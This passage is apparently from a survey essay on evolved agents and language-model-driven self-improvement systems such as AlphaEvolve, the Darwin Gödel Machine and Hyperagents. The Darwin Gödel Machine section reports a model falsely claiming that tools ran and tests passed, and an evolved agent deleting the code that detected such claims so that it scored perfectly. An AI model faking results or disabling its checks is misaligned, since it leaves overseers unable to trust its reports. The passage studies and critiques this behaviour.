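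In *Environment-Driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents* (2010), Bredeche and Montanier evolved robots without a fitness score. Each robot broadcasts its genome to any robot within range. After a fixed time, the robot discards its genome, picks one at random from those it has received, mutates it and uses it to control its body. A genome spreads if it makes its robot meet many others. If the robots need energy to keep moving, it must also lead its robot to energy.

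These methods mostly evolve the controller that chooses a robot's movements, so they don't necessarily produce a motive that guides learning. But they show how a robot's body can keep running as one controller replaces another.

### The Artificial Id experiment

In the September preprint *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) used this kind of turnover to test whether a useful drive could evolve in a controller too simple to reason. The title uses Freud's word for instinctive urges to name such a drive. Shkolnikov proposes pairing the drive with a language model that works out how to act, but the experiment tests only the drive.

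A simulated body moves in a virtual Petri dish with two short-range signal sources, one of which contains food. A third signal gives a rough estimate of a source's location, and a weak built-in command pushes the body towards that estimate. The controller adds its own push. In the worlds that require sensing, the controller has 20 adjustable numbers, which determine how it converts sensor readings and body movements into forces.

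The experiment repeats the following cycle:

1. A controller takes charge of the body. It has an internal clock that it cannot observe.
2. The clock runs twenty times more slowly when the body is near food.
3. When the clock runs out, the system picks a living controller at random, copies it with mutations and puts the copy in charge of the same body. The body keeps its position and speed.

No controller receives a reward for approaching food. But if it spends a share p of its time near food, its clock runs at an average rate of 1 − 0.95p, so its lifetime is multiplied by:

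1 / (1 − 0.95p)

A controller that spends 40 per cent of its time near food lives about 1.6 times as long as one that spends none, and one that spends 80 per cent lives about 4.2 times as long. The system picks parents at random from living controllers, so those that live longer have more chances to be copied. Shkolnikov acknowledges that this amounts to a fitness criterion for the population, even though no individual controller receives a score.

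Each condition had 2,048 parallel lineages and three runs with different random seeds. The runs lasted 100 controller lifetimes, and Shkolnikov measured the share of time spent near food over the last 20.

In World 1, where the rough estimate of the food's location was fairly accurate, evolution produced a nearly constant backward push. The push slowed the body so much that its heading stopped updating, and together with the built-in command it held the body just inside the feeding area. A constant push that used no sensors produced the same improvement. A hand-built controller that used the sensors did better, so evolution had settled on a simple solution when a better one was available.

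Shkolnikov first interpreted this behaviour as steering, then redesigned the experiment after finding that it wasn't. In World 2, the food could move while the estimate stayed out of date. The best constant push now kept the body near food only 40.5% of the time. The evolved populations reached 68.4%, 74.0% and 85.6%, up from 3.4% at the start, and also beat a hand-built sensing controller, which reached 67.4%. Removing the signal for the food's direction sharply reduced their performance, which is good evidence that they had evolved to use it. The constant-push comparison rules out the trick from World 1, though not every possible controller without sensors.

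World 3 began with successful controllers from World 2. Halfway through, Shkolnikov swapped left and right in the food-direction signal, so the controllers steered away from food. Populations that stopped evolving spent less than 1 per cent of their time near food. Populations with inherited variation, including variation in the size of mutations, recovered to above 0.405 in all three runs. The typical weight on the food-direction signal changed sign, which corrected for the swap.

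Recovery was much less reliable when mutation size was fixed. One fixed size left populations near zero in all three runs, while another led to final values of 0.442, 0.531 and 0.048. Letting mutation size evolve may therefore have helped, though three runs are too few to measure how much.

In a separate test, Shkolnikov moved the food to the other source and left the sensors alone:

| Population | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
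|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution continued | 0.802 | 0.540 | 0.715 |
| Evolution stopped | 0.433 | 0.173 | 0.198 |

The evolving populations shifted their behaviour towards the new food source. But when Shkolnikov altered the motor's strength or the food's size, the existing controller often still worked without further evolution.

The experiment gives reasonable evidence that a tiny controller can acquire and revise useful behaviour when the environment affects only how long it lasts. It doesn't test evolved motives combined with learning, because the controllers don't learn during their lifetimes. Instead, selection directly changes the rule for moving the body. Ackley and Littman's much earlier agents inherited a motive and used it to learn new behaviour, so they were closer to the full proposal.

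The evidence is also narrow. The 2,048 lineages in each run shared a world, a starting population and a sequence of random numbers, so each run counts as one independent result. Shkolnikov tested one kind of body and one kind of reason to stay somewhere. Nobody has tested the proposed link to a language model, or shown that a drive evolved in a Petri dish would help the model choose which task to pursue.

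### Whether the gains continue

None of these experiments shows evolved drives and learning producing continued gains beyond what the populations needed in the world where they evolved. Two of them show populations recovering from a change, which is different from gaining abilities. After Shkolnikov moved the food, the populations found it again, but their results were about the same as in World 2. Bailey's population learned to deal with coins that had become harmful, which restored the way of life it already had. Continued gains would require later populations to outperform earlier ones in tests outside the world where they evolved.

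Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) came closer to such a test in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*. They evolved the bodies of simulated creatures, whose neural networks learned to control those bodies during each creature's life. Evolution favoured bodies that learned faster. Bodies that evolved in more complex environments also helped new neural networks learn tasks that had played no part in the bodies' evolution. This is evidence that selection and learning can produce bodies that are useful beyond their original environment. But the researchers evolved bodies instead of motives, and supplied the rewards for every task.

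A similar test of evolved motives would take the reward from several points in a long run and give each one to new agents with untrained action networks. Those agents would then learn for the same number of steps in worlds that played no part in selection. If rewards from later generations consistently led to more skills, selection would be improving the motive. If the improvement continued for as long as the original world kept changing, the combination of evolved rewards and a changing world would have passed a much harder test than any described here.

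Starting with untrained agents is essential because of shielding. A late population might perform well through inborn behaviour even though its evaluation network has decayed. Testing the whole population would then make evolution look successful, but training a new agent on the population's reward could show that the reward no longer leads to useful learning.

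## Language models as the source of variation

Most of the genomes described so far changed at random. Tierra flipped bits, Avida swapped instructions, and selection removed the many copies that no longer worked. Researchers can now have a language model make the changes by reading a program and writing a new version. The population still needs a test and a rule for choosing parents, but far more of the changes make sense.

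### Changes that keep a program working

Suppose a program averages a list of exam marks and crashes when the list is empty. Replacing a random character won't fix the crash and will often stop the program from running at all. A language model can add a line that checks for an empty list, because it has learned from a lot of code.

The gap widens when an improvement needs several changes at once. A program of 1,000 characters, written with an alphabet of 100, has about 100,000 possible single-character replacements. If an improvement needs three particular replacements and has no effect if any one is missing, three random edits will produce it about six times in 10¹⁵ attempts. Avida's programs overcame this problem only because simpler functions earned rewards along the way. A language model can make several related changes in a single step, such as renaming a function and correcting every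 line that uses it.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search among programs that mostly don't work needs some prior knowledge to be practical, and that a language model's knowledge can speed up the search by orders of magnitude. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this use of language models to *Evolution through Large Models*, in which Joel Lehman and colleagues used models trained on code to mutate programs.

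Model-written changes still fail often. In one of the systems below, nearly half of them produced a program that could no longer edit code. Models also tend to propose changes that resemble their training data, so the search depends on selection to pick out the unusual proposals that work.

### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system built at Google DeepMind for problems whose solutions a computer can score. It works as follows:

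1. **Set-up.** A user supplies a complete program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes a function that runs any version and returns a score.
2. **Parent choice.** The system draws one program from its archive to improve and several others as inspiration. The archive combines ideas from MAP-Elites with separate "island" populations, which helps to keep its programs varied.
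3. **Proposed edit.** A language model receives these programs with their scores and writes replacements for particular passages. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplies many proposals, and a stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, supplies occasional better ones.
4. **Test.** The system runs the new program. It can start with easy cases, so that it wastes little computing on failures.
5. **Retention.** Promising programs go into the archive with their scores and can become parents or inspiration later.

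AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code with thousands of proposals from its language model. FunSearch, an earlier system, evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids, of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method uses 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. Larger matrices can use AlphaEvolve's procedure on blocks within blocks, so the saving compounds. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the count falls from 49⁵ to 48⁵, or by about 10 per cent.

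AlphaEvolve found this procedure indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such procedures. The program started as a standard optimisation method, and the changes that Novikov and colleagues printed took 15 mutations. The test rounded each number in a candidate procedure to the nearest integer or half-integer to make sure the procedure was exact. Novikov and colleagues published the result, so anyone can check it by multiplying it out, without trusting the model or the company.

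AlphaEvolve's developers also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems and report that it matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source system of the same kind, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The method therefore doesn't depend on Google's own software. But each run optimises a score that somebody chose, like the genetic algorithm for bus timetables, and nothing in the system leads it to take up a different problem afterwards.

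### An agent that rewrites its own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether a rewrite helps.

The system evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model whose weights stay fixed (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment) and the Python code around it. This code serves as the genome and contains the agent's instructions, tools and way of working. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

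The loop runs for 80 iterations:

1. **Archive.** It begins with the first agent.
2. **Parent choice.** An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with the share of tasks it solves, a, and falls with the number of working offspring it already has, n. Its weight in the draw is 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).
3. **Proposed edit.** Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's record on a task it failed and describes one general improvement. The parent then makes that change to its own code.
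4. **Test.** The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt a larger set.
5. **Retention.** Every new agent that runs and can still edit code stays in the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

For example, an agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5 with no offspring and 0.1 with four. An agent that solves 20 per cent of the tasks and has no offspring has a weight of about 0.05. The search therefore favours good agents but continues to select weaker ones at times. The third step, in which o1 works from a recorded failure, comes close to the deliberate mutations that Turing hoped for.

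Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified asks an agent to fix problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot sets programming tasks in several languages. To see which parts of the loop mattered, they ran versions with one part changed. The scores are percentages of tasks solved on subsets of each benchmark:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
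| Full loop | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0 | 14.0 |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and had started making several attempts at a task, using another model to pick the best.

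The archive made the largest difference. When only the latest agent was kept, one bad change could spoil everything that followed, and scores barely moved. In the full SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents before the lineage beat all its predecessors. One lineage that evolved EQU in Avida had a similar dip.

More than half of the gain didn't require agents to get better at rewriting agents. When the first agent made every edit, the score still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and by 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. The versions were not run on equal budgets. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version with a fixed editor and the version without an archive each cost about $10,000.

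Self-rewriting seemed to make the edits more reliable. In the full loop, 51.3 per cent of new agents kept the basic ability to edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the first agent made every edit. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the differences on that benchmark are probably not due to chance.

### Gains outside the test and a cheat inside it

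Benchmark scores determined which agents became parents, so a higher score could reflect adaptation to that benchmark alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the finished agents on another benchmark and with another model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the starting agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent with the same model.

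Transfer in the other direction helped much less. The best Polyglot agent, evolved with the small model o3-mini, raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent. When the same agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its Polyglot score rose from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. There is evidence of capability growth, but it is uneven and all of it concerns programming.

SWE-bench Verified has also lost much of its standing. OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in February 2026, after an audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems and that many of the tests it examined rejected correct solutions. Training on the problems probably doesn't explain the whole rise from 20 to 50 per cent, because the starting agent used the same frozen model. The researchers also gave o1 access to the benchmark's hidden tests when it suggested improvements, but they inspected the records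 and code changes and found no sign that agents had stored the answers.

Cheating did occur in a side experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that didn't falsely claim to have used tools. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run a tool and that every test had passed, without running anything. The researchers' code inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If the model wrote those markers in its ordinary text, it was imitating a tool call, and the score went down. The highest possible score was 2.

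After 150 iterations, one agent had reached 1.67 by reducing the problem. Another had reached 2.0, after only two changes in its lineage, by deleting the code that recorded the markers. The detector then had nothing to find, and the model could keep inventing results. The instructions prohibited agents from changing the markers, and the detector's code was hidden from them. This kind of cheating was more common when agents could see that code.

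Random mutation can also produce such shortcuts, as when some of the Z80 programs evolved to behave differently during a test. But a language model can write a working shortcut in one edit, and in this case the researchers found it only because they checked more than the score.

### Whether the improvement procedure improves

Several successors each change a different part of the loop. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of clades, meaning an agent and its descendants. This suits searches where a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task rather than between tests.

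The Darwin Gödel Machine is also limited by the step that turns a failure into a suggestion, which never changes and was designed for coding. Getting better at its tasks helps the system improve itself only because both consist of editing code. An agent that became better at writing poetry would not become better at improving itself as a result.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed that restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts: a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the program. The meta agent can rewrite itself as well. The researchers evolved hyperagents on two tasks in the same run. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The search used walking forward as its task, while the final test asked for a reward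 that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. These are the median test scores from five runs:

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

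The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so the score doesn't measure how well the model could judge papers, and part of the early gain came from learning to use the right format. A human-built reviewing agent scored 0.630. The difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted version wasn't statistically significant, so the fairest conclusion is that automatic changes to the improvement procedure matched what an engineer could do by hand.

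To test the procedure itself, Zhang and colleagues took meta agents from finished runs, froze them, and gave each 50 iterations to improve a new task agent on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of zero, and those from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine achieved little, but those from the hyperagent runs produced substantial gains. After a further comparison, the researchers attributed nearly all of the benefit to the transferred meta agent rather than to the task agent that came with it. Hyperagents had also developed ways to store what they learned and track their performance across attempts.

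The improvement procedure therefore improved, and the improvement carried over to a new subject. Some of the gain may simply reflect an ability to fix answer formatting, because the new task agent again started at zero with answers in the wrong format, a fault that the transferred meta agents' ancestors had already had to fix. The result also compares the procedure only before and after one period of evolution. Acceleration would require each new procedure to produce a better successor faster than the last one did, over many rounds and on the same budget, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they haven't established.

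### A growing set of opponents

A fixed benchmark stops being useful when agents solve all of it, so Kumar and colleagues instead used opponents in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share one circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and the last one running wins. A warrior can kill a rival by writing an instruction into its path that stops whatever executes it. Code and data share this memory, so warriors can also overwrite themselves.

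The algorithm starts with one warrior. In the first round, it evolves a second warrior to beat the first, and in each later round it evolves another to beat all the earlier champions together. Within a round, GPT-4.1 mini writes the mutations, and a MAP-Elites archive keeps warriors that differ in how much memory they touch and how many processes they start.

The first experiment used a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people:

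| Method | Human warriors beaten |
|---|---|
| One warrior written by the model without evolution | 1.7 per cent on average |
| The best of eight attempts, counted together | 22.1 per cent |
| Evolved specialists, counted together | 89.1 per cent |

This is good evidence that selection adds a great deal to what the model can write unaided. But the specialists were brittle. On average, a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent of the human warriors.

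Kumar and colleagues then ran many rounds from each of 96 different starting warriors. They tested every champion against 317 human-written warriors that had played no part in selection, which gave an outside measure of its ability within the game. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of these warriors, and one of the strongest reached 84.5 per cent.

At the same time, novelty declined. Champions from different runs became more alike in how they performed against the human warriors, although their code remained as varied as before. Within a run, behaviour also changed less from one round to the next. This slowdown is partly a result of the setup, because the newest champion is one of two opponents in the second round but one of 20 in the twentieth. However, training warriors against the last ten champions instead of only the latest reduced the number of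 rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77 per cent.

An arms race can increase capability while producing less and less novelty. The warriors converged only weakly, and on the fitted curve full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Even so, constantly changing opponents did not push the warriors to play in increasingly varied ways.

### AI work on building AI

The language model stays frozen in all these experiments. At the companies that train such models, AI systems also help develop their successors, which creates a longer feedback loop. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the language model it runs on.

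In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic gave a broader measure. It estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

The share of the work that AI speeds up also doesn't translate directly into overall speed. Suppose AI makes 26 per cent of a project ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The project then takes about 77 per cent of the original time (0.74 + 0.026), so it is only 1.3 times as fast.

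In September 2026, Cunningham and others judged that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. Turing's comparison with an atomic pile helps to explain what that would take. If each improvement leads to another half its size, a first gain of 1 grows to a total of 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds 2. If each leads to a larger one, the total grows without limit. AI can therefore contribute a lot to its own development while the process still depends on new effort from people.

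### What people still supply

Once a run of AlphaEvolve or the Darwin Gödel Machine begins, the program can choose parents, write edits, run tests and update the archive without human intervention. This is more autonomy than in Turing's scheme, in which an experimenter judged every version. People still provide the base model, the test and the budget.

The base model limits what the edits can achieve. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performed better with stronger models. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor raised the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent's SWE-bench score from 50.0 to 59.5 per cent without further evolution. In Core War, however, larger models made no significant difference in preliminary trials.

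The test determines what counts as an improvement. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides AlphaEvolve's scoring function, and that providing it can be a large part of the research. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Shkolnikov likewise points out that agents that rewrite themselves can change how they pursue an objective, while an external score determines which changes survive. This is also true of Hyperagents. Their main experiments kept parent selection fixed as well, although the researchers made a preliminary attempt to let the system change it.

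The researchers paid $22,000 to produce and test 80 new agents, or about $275 each. In Tierra, a program that used less processor time could leave more copies. Here, a coding agent that makes several attempts at every task uses more computing, but if it solves more tasks, it is more likely to become a parent. The extra computing does not reduce its chances of being selected as long as the researchers keep paying for it.

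## Language-model agents left running without a task

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine each need a score that somebody chose. Several research groups have run capable models without a score to see what the models do. The groups use language-model agents, which are programs that run a language model in a loop with memory and tools, so that the model's outputs become actions. The models' weights stay fixed in all these experiments, so an agent can learn only by writing text that it or another agent reads later.

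### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues gave coding assistants a body on a simulated island. In the main experiment, 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours alone on their own copy of the island, which has platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent reads a list of the objects and their positions, and it can walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things. Throwing the rock hard enough creates extra cubes. The island has no score, and the instructions suggest no particular activity.

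Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool had asked a similar question in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), but their agent worked with files instead of controlling a body, and they explicitly instructed it to propose tasks.

The island set-up also pushes the agent to keep going. A persona file describes it as curious and easily bored. Whenever the agent ends its turn, the program prompts it to continue doing whatever it wants. Every hour, the program clears the model's context and puts the objects back, so only the agent's own files survive. Cloos and colleagues added these resets because agents otherwise became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. This suggests that such a model will not keep exploring indefinitely if simply left running.

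With the resets, the agents built towers, climbed, arranged cubes in patterns, threw cubes through the ring as in basketball, and tested how objects move. Eight of the 13 reached the highest platform, the Spire, and four built towers of at least ten blocks. They often returned to an activity but changed the details. One agent drew a figure in each of 25 consecutive hours, including a heart, a butterfly and a sailboat. Another made several discoveries about climbing and throwing in its first 13 hours, then used the same twelve cubes to lay out a different pattern every hour from hour 15 to hour 30. Some agents rested, answering each request to continue with a single dot.

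To find out whether any of this made the agents more capable, Cloos and colleagues gave them four goals that they hadn't practised for. Each agent had one hour per goal. The comparison group had the same model but no experience of the island:

| Goal | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
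| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

This advantage came from the agents' notes. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so to build more, an agent has to make cubes with the rock. When the researchers deleted every mention of that technique from one agent's files, that agent built two towers on average instead of six, and its scores on the other goals didn't change.

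Six agents also discovered that a block thrown mid-jump goes much higher. The island's designers didn't know this, because a coding model had added the rule while writing the simulator. Deleting the discovery from one agent's files increased the time that agent took to land a block on the Spire from 60 seconds to 19 minutes.

Notes can also stop an agent from learning. One agent recorded as a verified fact that jumping is useless for climbing, and advised its future self not to waste time on it. It never got onto a raised platform, although the other 12 agents all learned to jump onto them. Another agent wrote that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that belief.

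These tests give good evidence that an agent without a task can acquire useful knowledge. But they compare agents only at the start and after 30 hours, so they can't show whether the agents were still learning at the end. Testing copies of the files from hours 10 and 20 would help settle that.

The results also depend heavily on the model. Cloos and colleagues ran five agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, and both groups took up a much narrower range of activities than the Claude agents. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more time editing files or resting. Five more Claude agents ran without the persona file and with a shorter prompt, and their range of activities was not clearly different. But they still received the memory templates, which encourage an agent to experiment because they have labels for verified facts and untested hypotheses.

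### A budget instead of a reward

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran a less controlled experiment in *OpenLife*. They gave six agents access to the internet, chat channels and payment services, and reported on about twelve weeks of activity. The agents ran on several models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT. Each agent started with $600 and paid for every call to its model, and running out of money counted as death.

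An agent's memory is a network of short statements. One statement might record that the agent submitted an essay, and another that a site rejected it. A language model assesses whether two statements are related, how, and how strongly, so it can link the submission to the rejection even if the two share no words and came up only once. Other background processes monitor messages and balances, suggest actions, prompt the agent with a reflective question, or build a missing tool.

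OpenLife also replaces numerical reward with judgments in words:

1. A background process turns recent activity into pairs of actions and outcomes.
2. A language model assesses each pair. It might note, for example, that posting the same message widely drew little response.
3. Another process looks for lessons that recur and uses them to revise a policy file.
4. The agent reads the file when it next wakes, and can follow the policy or ignore it.

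Masumori and colleagues argue that reducing these judgments to one number would bring back the fixed objective they wanted to avoid. A written judgment can record more about a failed essay than a score of −1 can, but it still depends on the judging model's own standard for a good outcome. The researchers haven't yet measured whether the policy files improve behaviour.

A test with twelve questions compared the memory graph with an index of the whole memory. A language model that didn't know which method had produced each answer rated the graph's answers 2.53 out of 3 for relevance and the index's answers 2.36. That difference is too small to mean much with twelve questions, but the graph used only 721 tokens (pieces of text) per question, compared with 20,226 for the index.

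None of the agents earned enough to survive on its initial balance, so from 9 May the researchers provided a basic income of $15 a day. After 85 days, one agent sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5. The researchers also created accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for. Since the basic income kept agents running whether or not they earned anything, the budget didn't select for better earners.

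The agents sent more messages without a prompt from anyone else after their instructions changed. The software's original instructions stated that the agents had no independent goals, prohibited them from pursuing self-preservation, and discouraged them from speaking when idle. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed those instructions and told the agents that they were artificial life. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate spontaneous change from the effect of the new wording.

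The definition of a spontaneous message may also have affected the later figures. A message counts as spontaneous if nobody has written in the previous 15 minutes, so the share of spontaneous messages can rise just because a channel gets quieter. Total activity fell after the basic income began, while the spontaneous share stayed high.

The second measurement is how easily a program could tell the agents' writing apart. In text that agents wrote on their own, this rose from almost nothing in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above its starting level. In shared conversations, the agents remained almost indistinguishable. Masumori and colleagues call the increase individuation, but note that the measure reflects what agents write about and not a stable personality. Different models with different projects would likely write about different things.

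Masumori and colleagues report that a model that can solve an assigned problem is much weaker at finding and solving problems whose solutions would keep it running. This negative result is the most useful finding for the unsupervised proposal.

### Notes that outlast their makers

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, adds reproduction and inheritance. Its agents live on a 50-by-50 grid whose opposite edges join up. Each run begins with 20 agents, all using the model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. An agent starts with 50 units of energy, loses one per step and gains more by walking onto food. It dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps, whichever comes first.

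An agent can give or steal energy, send messages to its neighbours and spend energy to reproduce. Its offspring inherit personality traits, such as openness and dominance, each with a 50 per cent chance of a small random change. The genome is a few numbers that the program inserts into the prompt, and the model never changes.

Agents can also create artifacts, pieces of text that stay on the grid. Other agents can read, change, carry or destroy them, so an artifact can pass information to agents born long after its maker died. In Core, the main version of the experiment, food was scarce and agents were given only their current observation, their previous action and a short note they had written to themselves. They were told they had no set goal, but exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing and fighting were suggested as options.

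The researchers ran eight versions, with five runs of each. A run lasted at most 3,000 steps and ended early if everyone died. These six versions show how much the results varied:

| Version | Difference from Core | Average length in steps | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | None | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Inert | Agents could write artifacts but not read them | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| No motivation | The prompt suggested no possible goals | 1,590 | 2.33 |
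| Long memory | Agents saw the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 |
| Abundance | Food was plentiful and agents saw the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 |
| Creative | The prompt encouraged creation and innovation | 108 | 9.62 |

The Creative populations lasted little longer than one maximum lifetime. Their agents wrote prolifically, seldom looked for food and hardly ever reproduced. Agents in Abundance also died out early despite having plenty to eat, and fought more than agents elsewhere. Both versions with more history had poor results, which *TerraLingua* attributes to the extra information the model had to handle. Removing the suggested goals hardly affected survival but more than halved the number of artifacts per agent. Much of the creative activity in Core therefore depended on one paragraph of the prompt.

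Of the other two versions, one removed the personality traits and the other deducted 10 units of energy for each artifact. The researchers report that the deduction led to rapid extinction.

### Whether the notes improved

Some artifacts clearly built on earlier ones. In one Core run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for cooperation, then to a formal protocol for sharing energy and a detailed master plan. Near the end of another run, some agents posted orders to report to a command hub, and others answered with manifestos for independence. The researchers used Claude models to score each artifact's novelty and to infer which earlier artifacts had influenced it. The longest chain of influence averaged 175 artifacts in Core and 102 in Abundance, but chains stayed short in Inert.

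*TerraLingua* concludes that Core supported cumulative culture. The chains are reasonable evidence that agents reused and extended one another's texts, but the comparison between versions is weaker than it looks. Core ran about four times as long as Abundance, which gave its agents more time to build long chains. Agents in Inert had little chance of building them because they couldn't read the artifacts.

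Differences in run length also make the novelty scores hard to compare. In Core, 0.21 per cent of artifacts were highly novel, compared with 1.06 per cent in Abundance. The first artifact of any kind scores well because nothing like it exists yet, as when an agent got the maximum score for writing "Hello, I'm alive!" at step 0. Suppose two populations each write ten highly novel artifacts early on and none afterwards. The share would be 1 per cent for a population that died after 1,000 artifacts but 0.2 per cent for one that continued to 5,000. Counting novel artifacts in successive periods of the same length would be a better test of whether novelty continued.

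The researchers measured complexity by the text's vocabulary, sentence structure, compressibility and predictability. Creative had the highest average, 0.73, compared with 0.68 for Core and 0.60 for Inert. The Creative populations died after about 108 steps, so a population can score high on this measure with almost no time to accumulate anything. The measure also doesn't test whether an artifact is useful, so a long constitution would score higher than a short note with the right directions to food.

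Survival is closer to an external test of usefulness, and the artifacts did not clearly improve it. Populations that couldn't read artifacts lasted longer on average than those that could. *TerraLingua* suggests that this was because their agents had less to process. Shared notes may have improved coordination but taken up more attention than that benefit justified. With five runs per version, the difference could also be partly due to chance.

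### Languages that newcomers learn

A clearer case of useful inheritance comes from agents that did have a task. In *GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), two agents have to save a series of sick aliens. One sees the symptoms and can treat the alien, while the other has the list of treatments. They must exchange this information before time runs out, and every character they send uses one second.

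Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used an invented species because models given a human patient relied on prior medical knowledge. The match between symptoms and treatments also changes each round, so the agents can't succeed by memorising answers.

The researchers tested three strong models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, in runs of 15 rounds. They varied the time limit between 150 and 2,000 seconds, and in half the runs they let the agents discuss their results between rounds. They did ten runs for every combination, 120 in total. When time was short and the agents could discuss their results, they often developed compact codes that people couldn't understand.

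The researchers measured the change with perplexity, which is higher when an English language model predicts a text less accurately. Average perplexity rose from about 320 under the easiest time limit without discussion to about 1,700 under the tight limit with discussion. Random characters would also score highly, so perplexity alone doesn't show that the messages formed a language. Better evidence is that the agents could write and understand new combinations of the code's parts.

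The researchers then replaced one agent with a newcomer that saw earlier messages and the accompanying actions, but not the discussions in which the original pair had agreed on meanings. It could learn the code from use, and it asked questions about terms it couldn't work out from their parts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B didn't develop codes of their own but could learn existing ones.

An agent can therefore inherit a skill that its model didn't produce by itself, with no change to the weights. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues see this as a sign that models have the potential for cumulative cultural evolution. For a language to accumulate improvements, later teams would also have to make it better, for example by solving harder cases with the same number of characters. Here the pressure to improve it comes from the time limit and the score, which agents left without a task would not have.

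### Replay or new development

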